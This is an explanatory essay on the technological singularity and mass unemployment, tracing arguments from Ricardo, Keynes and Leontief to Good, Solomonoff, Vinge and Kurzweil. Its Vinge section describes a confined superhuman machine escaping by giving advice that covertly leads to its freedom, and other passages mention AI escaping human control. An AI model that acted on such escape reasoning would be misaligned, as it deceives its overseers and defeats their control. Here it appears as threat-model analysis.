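# The Technological Singularity and Mass Unemployment as Long-Term Ethical Concerns about Advanced AI

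## What the two concerns are and how they connect

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast that people can no longer predict or steer it. Most accounts of how it might happen involve artificial intelligence (AI) that designs better AI. In the same debates, mass unemployment means a future in which machines do so much work that most people cannot make a living from paid jobs. Surveys of AI ethics sometimes group the two as long-term concerns, and both start from machines that can do what now takes a skilled person. They are still separate predictions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. Both terms also have several meanings.

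### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were confusing three distinct ideas. One is accelerating change, the idea that new technology helps people make more technology, so the pace of change increases. On this view, anyone who expects the next fifty years to bring about as much change as the last fifty will guess too low. A stronger version, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive.

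Another idea is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. This is what the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had in mind when he introduced the term in 1983: nobody can work out what a mind much cleverer than their own would do. Yudkowsky's illustration is chess. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (A spectator could still have bet sensibly on Deep Blue to win, so the horizon hides some things better than others.)

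The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then do the same.

The modest versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical doubling of computing power to 2099, well past the arrival of AI smarter than people, assumes that the smarter machines will not speed up the doubling, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. They also assume that the machines' effects are predictable, which contradicts the idea of a horizon beyond which prediction fails.

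The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses of the term. The loose sense is ever faster change with unpredictable results. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are AI programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four. Speed would therefore be infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics presumably forbid this, though the physical limits may be far above the capacity of the human brain. The moderate sense, which he treats as the core one, is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without infinities.

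That choice makes sense because the intelligence explosion is the version that includes a mechanism. A trend can continue or stop for many reasons, and it is hard to check in advance whether prediction will fail. The claim that better AI produces better AI at a growing pace has steps that can be examined separately, and most of the serious argument about a singularity concerns those steps. Everyday usage is looser. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, he described one continuing exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change in Yudkowsky's terms.

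The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, and each gain helps to produce the next. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as what drives that process. It also takes up an older distinction between weak and strong forms of self-improvement. A program that searches for better network designs by a fixed procedure improves only weakly, and its gains diminish. An intelligence explosion would need something like the strong form, in which the system also improves the procedure.

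Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The singularity hypothesis is that AI will improve itself fast enough to become superintelligent soon after it becomes about as capable as people.

Writers set the thresholds in different places. Chalmers defines human-level AI as having the intelligence of an average person, and superintelligence as being at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so his definitions don't depend on whether machines are conscious. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) set a higher threshold for AGI, which must match skilled humans at every cognitive task. The difference matters because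 an average person cannot do AI research. AI that only met Chalmers's threshold for human-level AI might take over a great many jobs but contribute little to its own improvement, while AI that met Trammell and Korinek's could do the research too.

### Four things called job loss

Talk of machines "taking jobs" can refer to at least four situations, and a single worker can go through all of them. One is displacement, in which machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people for, whether or not those people find other work. Suppose a translator's agency starts using software for first drafts, and she now spends her day correcting them for the same salary. The software has displaced her from a task, but she still has a job. Displacement can be enormous without leaving a society short of jobs. Farming employed over 60 per cent of the workforce in Europe and North America in 1800 and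 about 5 per cent by 2010, according to Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Suppose next that the agency dismisses the translator and she needs a year to retrain. Her unemployment is temporary but still serious. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI can cause this kind of unemployment. AI takes over part of the work in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office jobs. Employers then need fewer people in these occupations, and because firms are slow to cut wages, they lay some workers off. These workers must look for jobs in other occupations, but a software engineer, for example, may have trouble becoming an electrician. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive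 workers is unemployed. The economists do not assign this scenario a probability. In the model's long run, once workers have finished changing occupations, wages are typically higher than they would have been without AI.

In the third situation, the translator retrains and nobody has a use for her new skill either. John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known description of this problem in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he explained that technological unemployment arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would pass, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". The worry about advanced AI is that it would not pass, because machines could do both the new work and the old. Technological unemployment in this sense is lasting joblessness that retraining does not cure.

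Finally, customers may still pay the translator, but no more than the machine costs. If software does a day's translation for two dollars and her work is no better, she can earn only about two dollars a day. Official statistics might count her as employed, but she could not live on that wage. In practice such jobs may disappear, because minimum wage laws forbid them and employers know that people who cannot afford to eat do not work well. The same fall in the value of labour can therefore lead to wages below the cost of living or to lasting unemployment.

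Economic theory gives no single answer on whether full automation would push wages that low. Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task at least as cheaply as people. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once investors have built enough equipment for the larger workforce. But wages can fall if land or other natural resources are scarce, or if robots become so productive that investors buy them instead of the equipment that makes human workers productive.

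The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, falls in nearly every version of their analysis, heading towards zero as machines multiply. Workers could therefore become a negligible part of the economy without becoming poorer in absolute terms, so a collapse in the labour share is not by itself evidence of unemployment or poverty.

### How one scenario could lead to the other, and why it need not

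Companies pay people to do AI research, which includes thinking of experiments, writing and running code, and deciding what to try next. Full automation would cover every economically useful task, including this research, so machines would do the work that produces better machines. This could lead to an intelligence explosion. Conversely, a superintelligence that greatly exceeded the best human minds in nearly all fields could do most of the work that employers now pay people to do. John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm likewise write in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that after a singularity, intelligent machines could do all work, including research and engineering.

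The word "could" matters there, since neither scenario strictly entails the other.

It is easy to construct a scenario with severe job loss and no singularity. Korinek and colleagues' model produces a wave of unemployment but cannot produce an intelligence explosion. In the model, physical tasks that nobody can speed up or automate limit the pace of research, and AI's help with research adds well under one per cent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. This shows little more than that mass unemployment is possible without a singularity, because the economists built the limit into the model. They also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and they describe their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound.

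Even if AI research is automated, an intelligence explosion might not follow. Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research. When machines take over production, they can build more machines, and growth rises dramatically while the labour share collapses. When machines take over only research, the result is less certain. Growth may accelerate if many automated researchers can usefully work in parallel, or it may stay bounded if something else holds research back. Labour's share therefore shrinks most reliably when production is automated, while an intelligence explosion would depend on automated research. People might also choose to stop the process. Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones, including disasters, lack of inclination and deliberate prevention.

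The definitions allow for a singularity without mass unemployment, though it sounds odder. Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, while employment also depends on what the system costs to run, what the law permits and what customers want. Software might advance faster than robotics, which would leave a good deal of physical work to people. Some customers may also want a human to do the work. Trammell and Korinek report a conjecture that demand for human workers could survive full automation in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI's values. They point out that real spending on horses has fluctuated without approaching zero since motor vehicles took over most of their work. This is fair evidence that a market for old-fashioned services can persist, but poor evidence that such a market could employ most adults.

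A singularity could also happen without mass unemployment in two other ways. Economists count people as unemployed only if they want a job and can't find one, so a society that shared what its machines produced might have very little work and very few unemployed people. Human extinction, the worst outcome of a singularity, would also rule out mass unemployment because there would be no workers.

### Where the two concerns sit in AI ethics

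Gordon and Nyholm sort the ethical issues of AI into three periods. The short term is the early twenty-first century and covers autonomous vehicles and weapons, biased algorithms in law, privacy and surveillance, and decisions that nobody can explain. The middle term runs from the 2040s to the end of the century and covers the governance of AI, the moral and legal status of machines, human-machine interaction and "mass automation". The long term begins with the 2100s and covers the technological singularity, mass unemployment and the colonisation of space.

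This scheme places mass automation decades before mass unemployment. That order is coherent if displacement can go on for a long time before lasting joblessness follows, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes this without defending it. Some of the dates are already wrong, since the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, well before the 2040s.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which he revised in 2026, Müller treats the two concerns separately. He places the singularity under "long-term" ethics, a category he defines by thinking about the long run rather than by a date, and he remarks that it does not really matter whether the event is 3, 30 or 3,000 years away. He presents the standard case as two steps, first that AI will surpass human intelligence and escape human control, and then that disaster, perhaps extinction, has a significant probability. He discusses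 jobs under economics, as a present concern, and writes that AI's effect on the labour market is now clearly visible, which it was not in 2020. He thinks AI has so far increased employment overall, but sees signs that this will change. Whether "long-term" is still the right label for either concern is now disputed.

The two scenarios raise several ethical questions, the gravest of which is whether people would survive and keep control of advanced AI systems. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and an end to the human race among the dangers. If people do keep such systems under control, they must still decide whose values the systems should serve, and reasonable people disagree about values.

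The next issue is fair distribution. Most people now get their share of what an economy produces through wages. If machines did the work, people who owned no machines would need some other claim to a share. Müller approaches this through the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed choosing a society's rules as if one did not know whether one would be a labourer or an industrialist in it. Müller doubts that free markets in AI would produce a distribution that passes this test.

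Mass unemployment also raises the question of how people would find meaning without work. Keynes expected his grandchildren's generation to be rich, but he viewed their leisure with some dread. He thought that for ages to come everybody would need to do some work to be contented, though three hours a day might be enough.

Political power is separate from income, since a person can have a comfortable allowance and no say in who pays it. People whose work nobody needs also lose the ability to strike. Gordon and Nyholm raise a related fear that, some generations after a singularity, people might depend on machines in every area of life and be unable to go back.

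The last question is how to choose when nobody knows which of these futures, if any, is coming. Müller observes that being too cautious has downsides, as does taking too much risk. Part of the difficulty is fanaticism, philosophers' name for the view that a large enough gain or loss in the far future, however improbable, outweighs smaller and more certain ones today. Someone who accepts that view has a reason to put a remote chance of extinction ahead of nearly every present problem, including current unemployment.

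## 1821 to 1983: early arguments that machines could make workers redundant

In 1821 the English economist David Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He concluded there that machines often do workers serious harm. For years he had believed that labour-saving machines benefit everyone, apart from some inconvenience while workers move from one trade to another.

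### Ricardo's machine

In Ricardo's example, a single capitalist grows food and makes other necessities. He has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for employing workers. Each year he pays the £13,000 in wages, and the workers spend all of it on his goods while producing new goods worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of these himself, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital, and begins the next year with £13,000 for wages.

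One year he sets half the workers to build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, so nobody has suffered yet. But the other half produce only £7,500 worth of food and necessities. After he consumes his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ people the following year.

| | Before | Year he builds the machine | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
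| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The capitalist still has £20,000 of capital, because he now owns a machine worth £7,500, and if the machine makes goods cheaper, his £2,000 profit buys more than it did. But the fund that employed workers has shrunk by more than half. Ricardo explained that employment depends on the gross produce, meaning everything the country makes, but owners care about the net produce, meaning profits and rents, which can rise even when the gross produce falls.

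Ricardo's example assumes that employers can hire only as many people as they can feed from goods already in stock, which is a poor description of a modern economy. It also assumes that the machine is introduced suddenly and uses up capital that was already employing people. Ricardo conceded that real inventions come gradually and are mostly funded by new savings. He thought that cheaper goods would help owners to save more and eventually hire more, and that a country which discouraged machines would only drive its capital abroad. His example shows that the interests of owners and workers can conflict, because a machine can be profitable for its owner while reducing the demand for labour, but it does not show that machines normally impoverish workers.

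### The compensation argument and where it fails

Ricardo's earlier opinion was a version of the compensation argument, which holds that the savings from a machine create new jobs for the workers it displaces. If a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many, half of the stocking makers lose their jobs. Ricardo had thought that the owners of the capital that had paid these workers would use it to hire them again to make something else.

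*Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* (Mabry and Sharplin, 1986), a paper for the free-market Cato Institute, sets out a fuller version that starts from prices. Competition forces firms that use the machine to charge less. If customers respond by buying much more, the industry may need more workers than before. If they don't, they have money left over to spend elsewhere, which creates jobs there. This step fails when weak competition lets firms keep their prices up, or when customers spend what they save on things that take little labour to make.

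Building and repairing machines also creates jobs, but Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that making a machine must take less labour than the machine replaces, because a manufacturer buys one only if it costs less than the wages it saves. Jobs making machines can offset the jobs lost only if output grows a good deal, and they can't offset them at all once machines do the building and repairing.

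Owners can also reinvest their savings, but Marx doubted that there would be much to reinvest at first. He imagined a carpet manufacturer who pays 100 workers £30 a year each, dismisses fifty of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on machinery, which leaves none of it to employ anyone. Even if the machinery costs only £1,000, the remaining £500 would pay sixteen of the fifty at most. The manufacturer may make larger profits later and invest those. But Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that each new job was taking more and more capital to create. He put the figure at $10,000 twenty years earlier and $20,000 at the time of writing, and expected it to be easily $50,000 twenty years later. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty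 men per shift. Reinvestment creates few jobs when the new equipment needs hardly anyone to run it, and owners who see too few customers don't reinvest at all.

The argument therefore depends mostly on new products. Mabry and Sharplin hold that human wants are unlimited, so there is always something else to produce. That may well be true, but demand for a product creates demand for human labour only if people can make it at least as cheaply as machines can.

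As a fallback, Mabry and Sharplin argue that wages in other industries will drop until employers hire the displaced workers. By their definition, someone who loses a car factory job at $22 an hour and refuses other work at $12 is not involuntarily unemployed. A free market can always eliminate involuntary unemployment in that sense, but the wages required may be too low for anyone to live on.

Economists often answer fears about machines by citing the lump-of-labour fallacy, a phrase that goes back to the British economist David Schloss in 1891. The fallacy is to assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that every hour a machine works is an hour lost to people. People often make this mistake, but the worry about full automation does not depend on it. Suppose that the amount of work customers want grows tenfold and that machines can do all of it for less than a person's living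 costs. Employers would still have no reason to pay anyone a living wage, even though there was more work to do. Rebutting this worry requires showing that people would keep an advantage at some of the work, or that machines would stay scarce enough to leave them some. Economists have studied both possibilities in formal models since 2013.

Marx himself expected machines to keep pushing people into an "industrial reserve army" of the unemployed and half-employed, but not to eliminate work. In his account, this pool shrinks in booms and grows in slumps, and it holds down wages because employers can always replace a worker from it. He therefore saw redundancy as a permanent feature of capitalism that affects different people at different times. Wages in the industrial countries nevertheless rose greatly over the next hundred years, so if a reserve army was holding them down, its effect was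 weak.

### Keynes's two forecasts

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, early in the Great Depression. He saw technological unemployment as one of the growing pains of an economy that was improving too quickly. He forecast that by about 2030 living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that people might share out the remaining work by cutting the working week to fifteen hours.

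Keynes's first forecast required only modest growth. An economy that grows by 1.4 per cent a year quadruples in a hundred years, and one that grows by 2.1 per cent a year becomes eight times as large. Keynes thought that technical efficiency alone was already improving by more than 1 per cent a year. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, developed countries are now about as rich as he expected. He had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but they reached that level despite a world war and a roughly fourfold increase in the world's population.

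The same commentary puts the average working week at about 40 hours, so the forecast about leisure was wrong. The forecast was a reasonable guess in 1930. Leontief reports that the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. It then stopped falling, and in 1977 it was still 41.8 hours, even after an adjustment for longer holidays.

Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy by feeling superior to others. He expected people to satisfy the absolute needs fairly soon and then turn to other things. He seems to have underestimated how many new things people would want. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, observes that few Americans would settle for the health care, housing or information technology of 1930 in exchange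 for a shorter working week. Keynes's mistake is some evidence for the compensation argument, because people took much of the gain from machines as new goods and services, and other people found jobs producing them.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, to warn him about automatic factories. He published the warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour. He expected unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s. His argument is about what employers will pay, so the lump-of-labour reply does not answer it. However, he expected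 the new machines to come into wide use within ten to twenty years, which was too soon.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum with a similar message. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. They described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", and were most concerned about the last. Cybernation combined computers with self-regulating machines, and they believed it could produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Since people got their income mainly through jobs, the signers expected that as jobs vanished, many people would be unable to buy what the machines made. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

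As evidence, they noted that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, faster than before, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. They estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official count, which left out many who had given up looking. They also estimated that private industry on its own had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

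That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, with Reuther among its members. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete. The commissioners blamed the same unemployment on weak demand for goods and services, and wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They reasoned that when output per worker and the number of workers both grow, unemployment will rise unless total output grows fast enough to match both, less any fall in working hours. Output had grown by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960.

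The commission was right about the 1960s. The government cut taxes in early 1964, demand grew, and by February 1966, when the commission reported, unemployment was down to 3.8 per cent, according to an earlier post on Conversable Economist (2014). If machines had made millions of people unemployable, the extra spending would have pushed up prices without getting them hired. Spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the boom, but it could only put people to work if employers still had a use for them.

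Congress had asked the commission to look ten years ahead, and it did not try to predict anything later. Its own studies suggested that a major discovery took about fourteen years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect, so almost anything that would matter by 1976 was already visible. The commissioners also took hardship seriously enough to propose an income floor for families and public jobs for people whom nobody else would hire.

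### Workers and horses

Leontief reviewed the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 and argued that the same reasoning would have wrongly implied that horses' jobs were safe. The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, when there were about twenty million. They were eating more oats per head, and farm animals were working fewer hours. Leontief imagined a National (Horse) Commission in 1907 that extended these trends and calculated how much extra demand would keep every horse employed. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced horses. As farms got rid of their horses, output per remaining horse would have soared in the official statistics, but no amount of deficit spending could have kept the others employed.

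In an article excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* column, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee note that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the telegraph and the railways took over some of their work. This growth gave no sign of the decline that followed, which left only about four and a half million horses by 1959, according to Commonweal.

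Leontief returned to the comparison in 1983, when he predicted that human labour would lose its central place in production in the same way. In a newsletter article that year, which Conversable Economist quotes, he dealt with the idea that lower wages would solve the problem. A farmer could not keep his horses by feeding them less. Horses have a minimum wage set by biology: *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the tractor in American farming, puts the feed for one farm horse at about three acres of crops a year. Once a tractor did the work for less than that, the horse was not worth employing on any terms. (Ricardo had noticed the same competition from the other side. In one of his examples, a farmer feeds horses with the food that used to support fifty men.)

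Leontief did not think that people would share the horses' fate, because people can vote and own property. He remarked that horses with stocks and bonds would have kept prospering after losing their jobs. His favourite example was a prosperous Iowa farm family, who worked 75 or 80 hours a week in the 1930s and far fewer by the 1980s. The family's labour might earn no more than before, but the income from its machinery more than made up for that. Conversable Economist objects that this family stayed in farming, while about nine in ten of its neighbours left over the same fifty years.

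The tractor replaced farm workers as well as horses, so what happened to those workers is the best test of the horse comparison. In 1910 the United States had 12.1 million farm workers, about a third of its workforce, according to figures on the blog Minority Opinion (2012). By 1982 the share was 2 or 3 per cent. Manufacturing and services absorbed the people who left, and Steckel and White (2012) calculate in *Engines of Growth* that farm mechanisation raised the country's output by more than 8 per cent. Many people still suffered badly from the change. The 1966 commission described how new farm machinery pushed Black workers off the land and into cities just as the factory jobs open to them were disappearing.

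The tractor left horses with nothing to do but sent most people into other work, because horses can do little besides pull and carry, while people can learn a new trade. This is the best reply to Leontief, and it fits what came next. American unemployment was above 10 per cent when he was writing in late 1982, but it has fallen to 5.5 per cent or lower several times since, although incomes have become more unequal, as he feared. The reply holds only while there is work that machines cannot do. A farmhand who was replaced by a tractor could take a job in a factory or an office because the tractor could not do that job.

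## 1958 to 2005: the intelligence explosion, from Good to Kurzweil

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a founder of computer science who had died the year before. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by becoming infinite. The account is in Ulam's words and does not mention intelligent machines. The English writer Samuel Butler had come closer to the idea of such machines in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, arguing that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would one day rule over people.

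Alan Turing, another founder of computer science, said in a 1951 talk that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, explained why this might happen quickly.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described how it might start. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. Engineers would then educate the machine,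 teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

His best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
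2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine could design a better one in turn, and the gains would not shrink too fast. (This premise carries the weight.)
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 needs a small correction. People design computers in large teams, and a machine that outperforms any individual might not outperform a team, though many copies of it probably could.

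Good left premise 4 unstated, and it does not follow from the others. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 per cent better, which designs one that is 25 per cent better again, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine then designs a better one, but none is ever two and a half times as good as the first. Yudkowsky later described the issue as how fast a mind's abilities grow when it reinvests them in improving itself, and Chalmers restated Good's argument more formally.

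Good thought that people would never have to invent anything again after building an ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkward because people would depend on the machine's own advice on controlling it, and they would have no reason to trust that advice if the machine were not docile.

### When growth becomes infinite

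Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A computer whose speed doubles every two years is 32 times as fast after ten years and about a billion times as fast after sixty, but its speed is always finite.

Growth can become infinite on a particular date if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. In the earlier example of AI programs that design the computers they run on, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the total time in years is S = 2 + 1 + ½ + …. Half of S is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is S without its first term. So half of S equals S minus 2, and S is four years.

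| Years from the start | Speed if every doubling takes two years | Speed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite |

In the right-hand column, speed after t years is 4/(4 − t). Its growth rate is proportional to its square, because faster computers gain more speed from any given percentage improvement and their designers find improvements sooner. Exponential growth includes only the first effect.

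If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, growth reaches infinity after 20 years, instead of the four it takes when the doubling time halves. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero does not always produce this result. If the doublings take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, so growth accelerates for ever but is still finite on every date.

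Nothing physical can become infinitely fast. In the four-year example, less than nine hours remain after twelve doublings, and the next doubling must take just over four hours. No factory could replace the world's computers in that time. The equation must therefore stop being true before the fourth year ends, but it does not show when. If it fails after two doublings, computers will be only four times as fast, which would be unremarkable, but after twenty they will be a million times as fast.

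### Solomonoff's equations

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff built this kind of growth into a model of research. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts at the moment when AI can do the work of a computer scientist. He calls the size of the research community c, counting both people and machines, and sets it to 1 at the start. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. There are two equations:

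dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, because the cost of computing was then halving about every four years. A community twice as large would halve it in two. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes c infinite on a finite date for any positive R, so spending less only delays the explosion. If R is 1, meaning a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community has, c becomes infinite in about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21.

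Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. By 2025 the same ten thousand would cost $100 million, and with spending of $10 million a year, his equations would give infinite research capacity about 11 years later. He warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and instead estimated a hundredfold growth in capacity by then. He was less sure about the software, which needed a general theory of problem solving that might take one to fifty years.

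The model assumes that each halving of the cost of computing takes no more research than the last. That is a generous version of premise 4, but the result also holds under a somewhat weaker assumption. If each halving takes more research than the one before, the community still becomes infinite as long as the requirement less than doubles each time. If the requirement exactly doubles, growth settles down to an ordinary exponential, and if it more than doubles, growth is slower still. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on how quickly the research requirement grows, which researchers have since tried to measure for AI software.

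### Vinge's four routes

Good and Solomonoff both wrote about machines that do research. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

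He based these dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which three of the four routes depend on. He also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, hardware might be ten billion times too weak. Chips would then become too complicated to design, and their progress would level off in the early 2000s.

Vinge argued that if a singularity is possible, nobody can prevent it, because any country that bans automation gives others the advantage. This is too strong as a general rule, since governments have held back human reproductive cloning. But cloning never offered the prospect of comparable wealth or military power.

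Vinge also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each day for the masters would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to devise helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom. Designers could instead build strict rules into the machine, but he expected such rules to make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

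### Kurzweil's law and its critics

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a wide public and gave it a date, 2045. It relies on a law he had set out in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technology, like biological evolution, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. As it becomes more useful, people also spend more on it. Any single method eventually stops improving, as Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, but another method replaces it. He plotted 49 calculating machines and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

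Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This figure counts each decade at the rate reached by its end, so the first decade contributes 20 years and the tenth 10,240. Continuous compounding gives about 15,000 years.

This kind of growth never becomes infinite, because the rate doubles once a decade however much progress has already taken place. The historian Michael Bess seems to miss this in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books. Kurzweil had written in *Reinventing humanity* that the world would make another 20 years' worth of progress in 14 years, and then the same again in seven. Bess treats these steps as doublings, continues the series and finds it absurd. If each step took half as long as the last, the series would reach infinity in 2028. But the steps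 are equal amounts of progress, and at a rate that doubles every decade, the next would take about four and a half years and the one after that about three and a half.

Other critics attacked the data. Kurzweil's book includes charts of milestones, from the origin of life to modern inventions, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), on the website Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked whether such trends came from just connecting arbitrarily chosen dots. Kurzweil responded by combining lists that other people had compiled. This rules out the possibility that he picked the milestones to suit himself, but everyone who compiles such a list knows more about recent events than about remote ones, and combining the lists does not remove this shared bias.

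Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that the milestone charts show only that change has accelerated, and cannot validly be extended into the future. His date for the singularity therefore depends on other evidence. He expected scientists to work out how the brain operates within about twenty years, and computers in the 2040s to be billions of times more powerful than needed to simulate it. The forecast about the brain has not come true, but AI has advanced quickly anyway through neural networks trained on large amounts of data.

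The physicist Theodore Modis, whose own milestones Kurzweil had used, also objected to the computing trends. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off at a ceiling. An S-curve falls clearly below the matching exponential once it reaches about 13 per cent of its ceiling. Modis therefore expected trends that were already transforming society to grow by at most 14 times their current level. He also showed that Kurzweil had accepted exponential fits too easily, since an S-curve matched the growth of the American economy about three times as well.

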